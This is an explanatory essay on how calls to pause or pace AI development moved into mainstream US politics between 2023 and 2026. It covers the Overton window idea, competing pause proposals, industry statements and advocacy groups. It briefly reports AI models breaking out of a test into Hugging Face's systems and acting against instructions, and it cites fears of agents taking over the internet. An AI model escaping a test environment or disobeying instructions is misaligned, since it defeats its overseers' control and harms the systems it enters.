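# How Pausing AI Entered Mainstream Debate: The Overton Window, Advocacy Shows and Policy Change

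## The Overton window and the proposals called a pause

A pause on AI is a deliberate halt to a defined part of AI development. In 2023, researchers and executives asked in an open letter for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, and most American politicians and commentators treated the request as politically impossible. By September 2026, members of Congress were proposing bans, and the heads of three competing AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, had all said development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

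Commentators usually describe a change like this as a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming too extreme to hold office. Both that term and "pause" are less precise than they sound. People use "pause" for at least four proposals that would stop different things.

### Overton's idea

Joseph Overton worked from 1992 at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan, and died in a plane crash in 2003. According to the Mackinac Center, his idea began as an answer to prospective donors, who asked why they should give money to an organisation that cannot pass laws rather than to a candidate who might. Overton replied that politicians cannot pass whatever they like either. Only a narrow set of policies is politically safe for them at any time, and a think tank can try to change which policies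 are in that set. He called the set the "window of political possibilities", and his colleagues named it after him when he had died.

The Center's earliest essay on the idea for a general audience is by Russell (2006), a former summer intern there. He asks the reader to imagine a yardstick standing on end, with the most extreme policies on an issue at the two tips and every gradation in between. Only the policies along one stretch, the window, are politically possible. Russell explains this with public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats politicians as self-interested. Officeholders want to win re-election, or at least to leave their party strong for a successor, and they lose votes if they stray too far from what voters believe. A few legislators may take that risk, but most will not. An advocate whose policy lies outside the window therefore gains little by pressing legislators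 to adopt it, and does better to change what voters and legislators think.

Overton planned a brochure with a moving part. *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*, an article from the Center's news service, Michigan Capitol Confidential, describes his sketch as a sheet of yellow legal paper numbered 0 to 100 down the side, under a piece of plastic with a rectangle cut out of it. When the rectangle showed 30 to 60, a politician would not support a 20 per cent tax rate. Anyone who wanted that rate had to slide the plastic until it showed 20 to 50. Lehman (2009), the colleague who did most to spread the idea, adds that Overton ran the scale vertically, from less free at the bottom to more free at the top, so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. The window can also widen or narrow.

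Lehman argues that social change leads to political change, which then leads to changes in policy. His example is Prohibition. A social movement won a national ban on alcohol, and the ban ended after the movement weakened. Overton preferred to use Michigan's schools as his example. In the 1980s, Russell writes, a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not seriously consider charter schools, which receive public money and run independently of the local district. By 2006, charter schools were well established, and it was politically risky to propose restricting home schooling. The Center credits its own persuasion for part of that change. Donors were the first audience for this story. It illustrates the theory but does not test it, because neither Russell nor Lehman compares Michigan with a state that had no such think tank.

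### Treviño's scale

In a 2006 post, Joshua Treviño, a Republican commentator who worked at another free-market think tank, listed six steps an idea passes through as it gains legitimacy: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. A contributor to the liberal site Daily Kos reprinted much of the post and urged Democrats to copy the method. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, later described unthinkable ideas as too radical for public discussion and radical ideas as ones that activists debate outside the mainstream.

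Same-sex marriage in the United States is a reform that went all the way up.

| Step | Same-sex marriage |
|---|---|
| Unthinkable | For most of the 1980s no leading national politician supported it, and few gay organisations made it a goal. |
| Radical | From 1989 the journalist Andrew Sullivan argued for it in print. In 1996 Congress passed a law denying such marriages federal recognition. |
| Acceptable | By 2003 many people would openly defend it, though leading presidential candidates would not. The highest court of Massachusetts ruled for it that November. |
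| Sensible | Legislatures in Vermont, New Hampshire and New York legalised it between 2009 and 2011. |
| Popular | Gallup measured 53 per cent support in 2011, against 27 per cent in 1996. President Obama endorsed it in 2012. |
| Policy | The Supreme Court required every state to allow it in June 2015. |

Where each step begins is a matter of judgement. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* places same-sex marriage on the border between unthinkable and radical in 1991 and at "acceptable" or even "sensible" in 2003, but cites no polling for either. Events also did not follow the steps neatly. Same-sex couples were marrying in Massachusetts in 2004, seven years before Gallup found a national majority in favour, and unelected judges took the last step. Overton's mechanism depends on politicians' fear of losing office, so it fits Obama's timing much better than the Supreme Court's.

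Slow Boring mainly objects to a second meaning that the term has picked up. In Overton's version, an advocate argues for a policy on its merits, hoping to persuade people, while in the popular version an advocate demands something outrageous to make a milder demand look moderate. The broadcaster Glenn Beck's 2010 thriller *The Overton Window* helped spread the popular version. Whether this tactic works is an empirical question separate from whether Overton was right about politicians, and evidence for one claim would not establish the other.

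### What the metaphor leaves out

There is no agreed way to measure the Overton window. Overton's tax example works because tax rates are numerical, unlike most policies. Treviño warned readers not to get hung up on the accuracy of his list of school policies. Researchers who want an exact definition have to invent one. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse (2026)*, a simulation of people arguing online, uses two. The "hard" window has a fixed width, *w*, centred on zero, and a simulated person is penalized for voicing any attitude further than *w*/2 from the centre. The edges of the "soft" window are the most extreme attitudes that the person remembers others expressing. In this model, the choice of definition therefore determines whether extreme talk moves the window. An extreme remark widens the soft window for everyone who remembers it, but doesn't change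 the hard one. *POW* (2025), a study of the range of political views that language models will express, lists standard metrics for the window's boundaries as future work.

The yardstick also forces each issue onto one line. School policy involves at least the questions of who pays, who runs the schools and who inspects them. A voucher, which spends public money on private schooling, moves in different directions on different questions. Some evidence suggests that one line is less crude than it looks. *A Political Spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2025) found that members of the American public reliably place statements of political opinion on a shared scale from liberal to conservative. But generations of party politics have made that scale familiar. AI policy has no such line, and a voter who wants to stop a data centre near home may have no view about superintelligence.

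A divided country may also have more than one window. The New Republic argued in 2016 that Republican and Democratic voters each had a range of acceptable policies and that no national range remained. On this account, Donald Trump did not need to move a consensus to the right, because a bloc of voters liked his proposals before he made them. The article objected more generally that discussions of the window focus on the activists who supposedly move it and largely neglect the people whose opinions change.

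The Mackinac Center calls politicians "more followers than they are leaders". Lehman says a few can shift the window by themselves, but he expects others who step outside it to face hard re-election campaigns. Political scientists have found that politicians lead public opinion more often than this suggests. In field experiments that David Broockman and Daniel Butler published in 2017, American state legislators sent constituents official letters stating their positions on various issues. Constituents tended to move towards the legislator's position even when the letter gave almost no reasons, and those who had disagreed beforehand did not think worse of the legislator for it. A letter about state business is very different from a call to halt a major industry, but the result weakens both the assumption that politicians must wait for the public and the advice to leave politicians until last.

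### What people may say, what they favour and what they care about

In a 1986 book on press coverage of the Vietnam War, the media scholar Daniel Hallin described three spheres into which journalists sort ideas. They treat ideas in the sphere of consensus as common ground and feel no need to quote an opponent. They give both sides on ideas in the sphere of legitimate controversy, and they ignore or mock ideas in the sphere of deviance. Reporters and editors set the limits of Hallin's spheres, while voters set those of the Overton window, so an idea can be acceptable to one group but not the other. Newspapers may quote supporters of an AI pause respectfully, as one side of a debate, while no candidate dares to campaign for one.

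The policies people can discuss without ridicule are thus not always the ones they favour. Treviño, for example, rated school vouchers "acceptable" in Michigan, as part of normal debate, although they had recently been heavily defeated there. In an email to the Daily Kos contributor, he said that the method was meant to create political possibilities and that critics mistook it for a way to win elections or pass bills.

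Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds and weighs in their political choices, whatever their opinion of it. For years roughly nine in ten Americans have told pollsters that they favour background checks on all gun buyers, but Congress has not required them. A common explanation is that the minority who object care more and vote accordingly. Likewise, most poll respondents may favour pausing AI while almost nobody acts on that opinion. Conversely, a frightening incident may make people think more about AI without changing their opinion about what to do.

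### Four proposals under one name

A fixed-term halt to training stops the largest training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but leaves existing models in use. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted the laboratories to stop voluntarily and in a way outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if they did not.

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, would last until certain conditions were met, whereas the halt has an end date. The best-known version is an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 letter. Its signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Most present uses of AI could continue. The statement does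 not specify who would enforce the ban, which in practice would need national law, and a treaty to bind more than one country. The enforcer would also have to decide which systems come too close to superintelligence, since nobody can be sure in advance which training run would produce it.

A moratorium on data centres stops the construction of buildings that house AI companies' chips. A town or county can enforce one within its borders by refusing permits, usually for a limited time, while a national moratorium would require an act of Congress. Training continues in existing data centres, and a company refused by one county can apply in another. Many supporters are concerned about electricity bills, water and noise, and would accept more powerful AI if it were trained elsewhere.

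A verified slowdown does not require development to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company, with employee-like access, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though some of that coordination is legally difficult for competitors without government support. The last step is agreement with authoritarian states, above all China. ABC News reports that Amodei thinks the most feasible deal is a ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.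 Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that builds improved versions of itself would be the hardest. He hopes to gain perhaps a year or two.

Enforcement is the weak point. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, but evaluators who verify and report cannot by themselves make a company slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has since moved some of the burden of enforcement to the state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit on self-improving AI among the principles for legislation in Amodei's November follow-up.

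News reports often fail to distinguish between these proposals. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* described it as a call to help slow the release of the most advanced models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* was more precise, reporting that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if they had to and were not asking for a stop or a pause. One signatory, a Google employee, wrote that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Signatures like these are evidence that a slowdown has become respectable inside the industry, but not that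 a ban has.

### Advocacy shows and general-audience shows

Podcasts and video channels have carried much of this argument to the public. Some are advocacy shows, which aim to change what their audience believes or does about an issue. One example is *Doom Debates*, which the entrepreneur Liron Shapira hosts to raise public awareness of the risk of extinction from AI. Others are general-audience shows that cover AI risk as one subject among many. In July 2026, Altman went on *Invest Like the Best*, an interview podcast about business and investing, after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The Straits Times quotes him telling its listeners that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Most of Shapira's audience has presumably chosen to hear about AI risk, whereas people who tune in to a programme about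 investing have not.

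## How an AI pause became a mainstream subject, 2023 to 2026

### Three appeals in 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

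No company paused. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates told Reuters that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and the prominent researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun held an online discussion to explain why they thought a pause was a bad idea. Other critics, including the AI ethicists Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the signatories were worrying about imaginary future systems and neglecting people already harmed by existing ones. A professor could sign without much risk to their career, and so could Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company that same month. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

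A week later, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had written about the dangers of AI for some twenty years. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. A mainstream magazine had given him space, but the press corps still placed his demand in Hallin's sphere of deviance.

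The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 had a very different reception. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, asked people to sign a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks. TIME noted that no Meta employees had signed, and quoted the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who said that society could deal with present harms such as bias and misinformation at the same time. Because the sentence contained no proposal, a chief executive could now keep building AI while saying in public that it might kill everyone, without having to say that anyone should stop.

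### The quieter period

The interest did not last, and in January 2026 Amodei blamed some of the people who had raised the alarm. He wrote that when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable, and by 2025 AI's opportunities, more than its risks, were driving many political decisions. Amodei has a stake in this account, since some of those people wanted to close companies like his.

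The public record does support him on the direction. In May 2023, Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, at a hearing that Senator Ted Cruz chaired, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The British government called its November 2023 meeting of world leaders and AI companies the AI Safety Summit. France hosted a successor in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

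Researchers who left the companies in protest made little impression on politicians. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-led its work on keeping very capable AI under control, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that much of the public saw the resignations as an internal corporate dispute, coming a few months after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman. Small groups of campaigners kept asking for a pause, but people who supported one were still seen as activists.

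### A book and an unusual list of names

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its makers intend, that a superintelligence with other goals would have reason to remove humans as an obstacle, and that humans would lose. They propose a treaty under which the major powers would monitor advanced chips everywhere. Private owners would be barred from holding more than a set number of chips without monitoring, and the book suggests a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

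This was hardly milder than the TIME article, but the book still reached the New York Times bestseller list. Its cover and publicity pages carried praise from people outside the usual circle, such as Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended it but said he was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction. Evidently, a retired official could safely recommend the book but not its proposed treaty.

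On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It drew more than 50,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, and religious leaders. The signatories' politics set the statement apart from the 2023 letter. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Glenn Beck, the broadcaster whose thriller had helped popularise a version of Overton's idea, also signed, as did a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a priest who had advised the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry.

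A conservative commentator could thus call for a ban without seeming to join the left, and a Democrat could do so without seeming to follow Bannon. But most of the famous signatories did not hold political office, and the Overton window concerns what officeholders can support without losing their positions. The chief executives who had signed the extinction statement did not sign this one.

### January to July 2026

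At the start of 2026 Amodei, one of those chief executives, called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, even as he warned that AI more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields might be only a year or two away. He argued that the formula for building such systems is simple, so if one company refused to build them, another would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian states would carry on, and he saw no way to make them stop. The most he thought realistic was to deny those states advanced chips, which might give democracies a few years' lead in which to build more carefully.

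Amodei also said that talking about AI risk had become politically unpopular. However, he wrote that stronger evidence of imminent danger might one day justify much more drastic action. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's essay as affirming Anthropic's commitment to racing and ruling out doing very much.

Less than five months later, on 4 June, his company, Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark. They reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its systems. If the trend continued, they wrote, AI might design and train its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Small faults could then compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. They argued that the world should have some way to slow or temporarily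 halt work on frontier AI, the most advanced kind. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if there were a way to verify that other leading developers had done the same.

The conditions were demanding. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other. The two wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued might take the lead. Somebody would also have to decide in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who makes those decisions. A single company could pause immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which company was ahead.

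On the Monday of that week, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*. The timing fed an old accusation of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explained as hyping products as so good that they are bad. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic wanted the government to save people from Anthropic. Gary Marcus, a researcher and longtime critic of the industry, thought the company had no intention of pausing and called the offer a "cost-free piece of rhetoric", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Marcus was right that the offer required nothing of Anthropic at the time, because none of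 its conditions had been met. But the company floated a pause days after filing for a share sale, which suggests that its executives did not expect the idea to make investors panic.

That summer several AI companies disclosed security incidents in which their models had acted against instructions, and the mood inside the industry darkened.

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July with 1,134 names (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It had more than 1,200 a day later and 1,386 by September. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.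 He had also discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

The letter's wording made it easier to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, who was delighted with the result, credited the drafters with choosing "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". They also left out how bad things might get, so a person could sign without believing that AI threatened extinction or that the time to intervene had come. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

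State legislators went a little further on 4 September. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. They said such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

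On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he urged other staff to rethink their work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* added that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

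He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Fortune (2026) reported within two days that the post had over 150 million views. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had said much the same since 2023, including Hinton, Leike and, in February 2026, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team.

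Some of Coxon's former colleagues then took the more unusual step of agreeing with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he added. Two more of Anthropic's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Hubinger said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Researchers call such an estimate a p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger's was not high for the field, as Hinton had said 10 to 20 per cent and Musk had gone as high as 20.

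The number sounded insane to outsiders. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared it to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Many people thought Hubinger's post was either a terrible mistake or a deliberate advertisement before the share sale. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport was angrier, and treated the post as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Still, Hubinger had said plainly, while serving as a head of research, what Coxon had given up his job and his shares to say.

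On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call for a slowdown that reversed much of what he had written in January. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that, after the summer's incidents, he believed a more capable group of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. In January he had dismissed an agreement among companies in democratic countries, arguing that authoritarian states would keep going. He now made such an agreement the second step of his plan, and believed that the United States could keep its lead while carrying it out.

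His rivals answered within a day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI had made this a main subject of discussion in recent weeks. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis agreed too, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the proposal for outside auditors but wanted to be sure that a handful of companies would not end up in control. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also reported that OpenAI had already chosen to pause training on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was on hold until new safeguards were ready.

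Technology leaders disagreed about the means. Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could coordinate. Altman replied that nobody needed to wait for a waiver or legislation. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

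### The first political reactions

Cruz, a Republican who had championed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in 2025, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Coxon's post. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg writes that no earlier resignation had produced such an immediate and bipartisan political response. That is a fair description of the alarm, but Cruz had not endorsed a pause. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had been working on one before Coxon resigned. His plan would ban superintelligence and pause AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and he was now convening other senators for a briefing on the dangers.

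After Amodei's essay, the parties moved apart. On Sunday 13 September, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, endorsed Sanders' proposal in a national television interview and called for a pause on frontier research until it could be done safely. His support is a better test of the Overton window than any open letter, because he was standing for election that November. A group of House Democrats wanted the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to postpone the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Obama, who did not ask for a pause, had urged the party that week to find a clear message on AI. He thought the technology could be dangerous or beneficial, depending on whether anyone got it under control.

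Johnson refused to rush Congress into an emergency session to regulate AI, telling CNN that if it did so, "we will lose the race to China". Trump, speaking at his golf course in Ireland, said "whoever wins AI wins" and complained of negative voices, though he allowed that there could be guardrails. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* adds that he denied playing down the risks and expected AI to do more good than bad. Within days he called the talk of doom a hoax. Vance found it odd that so many companies were begging for regulation and said it felt like "a Trojan horse". NPR's *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI* tentatively linked his remark to the fear that large companies want rules only they can afford to follow. Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop pretending they needed permission.

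The Chinese government was no more welcoming. NPR's *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who warned that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI.

By mid-September, a chief executive could ask for a slowdown and expect his competitors to agree, a Democrat could campaign on a pause, and a Republican could say he was frightened. But Republican leaders still saw slowing down as losing to China.

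### A different request

The chief executives endorsed a different idea from the one people had laughed at in 2023. Yudkowsky wanted development to stop indefinitely, and the October 2025 statement called for a ban that would lift only when its conditions were met. Both proposals would stop the work first and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to resume. The companies' plan would let the work continue until those who wanted to slow it had brought competitors, governments and eventually China into an agreement that outsiders could check.

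Amodei wrote openly in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also maintained that the 2023 letter had made little sense, because models then could not deceive people or act in the world coherently enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument depends on the assumption that a pause is for studying existing models. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent the next ones from being built, and an early halt serves that purpose better than a late one.

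The gap had not closed by the end of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed that AI could not be built safely. By then Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company, the one step he had promised to take alone. But he was less open to a pause than Favaro and Clark had been in June, when they hoped the world would have the option of a temporary pause and expected Anthropic to join one if others verifiably did.

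## The case for demanding a pause in public

Campaigners for a pause had heard that it was infeasible long before Amodei wrote so in November 2026. When Holly Elmore began organising PauseAI US in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. They also thought extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. In her June 2026 essay *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore replies that people who make such forecasts mistake the present limits of debate for permanent ones. If she is right that a pause will "feel impossible until it feels inevitable", campaigners should keep asking openly for a full pause.

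### How people forget that they changed their minds

Elmore starts from the view that most people judge what is acceptable by the culture around them and remember only how they compare with it, such as "I'm kinder than average". When the culture changes, they apply the same comparison to the new standard, so they sincerely remember having always been on the winning side. In 2000, she writes, almost no one older than her in her circle supported gay marriage, and the adults she knew from church were annoyed at gay people for raising the subject in front of children. She believes such people have honestly forgotten feeling that way. This forgetting helps reforms last, but it also means that each new campaign meets people who assume today's limits have always existed and always will.

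Gallup's polls roughly match her memory, but the comparison with AI fits less well. Marriage campaigners had to change what most people thought, whereas Elmore says a pause polled well right after the 2023 open letter. The Berkeley experts agreed but told her voters did not care enough about it. Massachusetts could also let same-sex couples marry without waiting for other states, and no large industry lost money when it did, but a pause needs rival countries to give something up together. Elmore remembers people who thought civil unions should be enough. Vermont introduced those in 2000, nine years before its legislature allowed marriage, so the milder measure may have helped the bolder one pass.

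The same-sex marriage example also has a selection problem, since people cite it because it won. Campaigners for a world government have stated their full demand openly since the 1940s, and it is still a fringe cause. Experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but one famous success is little evidence of how often they are.

Elmore thinks the pause is now "zooming" through the Overton window, though some of her evidence is stronger than the rest. In the week she wrote, Mitt Romney, a former senator and presidential candidate, called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". But Romney no longer has to win elections, and he does not call for a pause in the words she quotes. She also cites David Sacks, who in 2025 had wanted to let the private sector "cook". He had just shared a newspaper article, with the caption "Yes", saying that AI development should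 stop immediately if the chief executives' dire warnings were true. Elmore treats this as a change of heart, but it may have been a jibe, because someone who thinks the warnings are hype can still agree that anyone who believes them should stop.

Her boldest claim is that Americans now rank AI danger as more important than abortion or guns, but she names no poll. The wording matters because someone who ticks AI on a list of worries may not mention it when asked to name the country's biggest problem. Without the question, date and sample, the claim is only an assertion. It is also the most important claim in her case, because the experts' main objection was that voters did not care enough.

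### PauseAI and the politician who agrees but does nothing

PauseAI, which is independent of Elmore's group, has organisers in more than 15 countries. It wants a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable general-purpose systems until people know how to control them, with a binding treaty and a standing body to enforce it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a shortage of good arguments is no longer the main obstacle. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who attends an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk and believes most of it, but does nothing because acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting and no constituent has written to her about it.

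Campaigners say that at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position but asked for more public support. Shapira said in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends* that PauseAI US and ControlAI, another advocacy group, had been hearing something similar from members of Congress, who found the concern legitimate but said few voters call about it. These accounts all come from campaigners, and the politicians may have cited a lack of voter interest just to turn them away politely. But if even some of them meant it, a few thousand letters might persuade them to act, while another briefing would not.

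Da Rui and Fournes favor asking for a pause in those letters, rather than something easier, because they think supporters cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policy options. They call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They agree with Amodei that a company or country that paused alone would not solve the problem. But they dispute that the race is unstoppable, and they think this belief is a major reason why nobody tries to stop it.

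They list five conditions for a treaty:

- a public mandate visible enough to reward the leaders who sign;
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
- people able to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI works on the first, third and last conditions, and leaves the others mostly to experts and policy organisations. The last condition is its answer to anyone who would rather wait for a frightening incident before demanding a pause. It borrows from the activists Mark and Paul Engler the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind", a surge of public participation that briefly makes achievable what had seemed impossible. On this view, only a movement that already exists can use such a moment, and campaigners who hold back their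 demand until then will find that nobody has heard of it.

This is closer to Overton's own idea than to the popular version, in which advocates make deliberately outrageous demands, because PauseAI actually wants the pause it demands. Da Rui and Fournes class PauseAI as "change agents", who organise the public, rather than "rebels", who force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. The distinction comes from the movement strategist Bill Moyer. PauseAI holds protests to show how much support it has, tries to keep them looking mainstream, and refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence.

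The movement's main weakness is its size. Da Rui and Fournes adopt the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, but the London protest they describe as the largest ever on AI safety drew 300 people. They had spent under $600,000 in three years, and wrote in an appeal for funds that their money would run out in October 2026. Reaching 15 countries on that budget is impressive, but a European politician concerned with votes would hardly notice a movement of this size.

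### Doom Debates

PauseAI mostly organises people who are already worried about AI, while Liron Shapira tries to persuade others to worry. He has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2007, and he used to lead chants through a megaphone at PauseAI protests. He also warned of AI doom on mainstream programmes such as *Dr. Phil*. In mid-2024 he started his own show, *Doom Debates*, because he was tired of "hate-listening" to podcasts on which investors like Marc Andreessen dismissed the danger and the host agreed.

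In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), a talk to online video makers, Shapira said the show aims to make more people aware of the risk of extinction and to improve public debate about it. He will consider the second aim achieved when a chief executive can no longer recite a prepared message on a podcast unchallenged. The two aims conflict slightly because Shapira takes part in the debates he hosts. He puts his own p(doom) at about 50 per cent, asks guests why theirs is lower and tries to change their minds.

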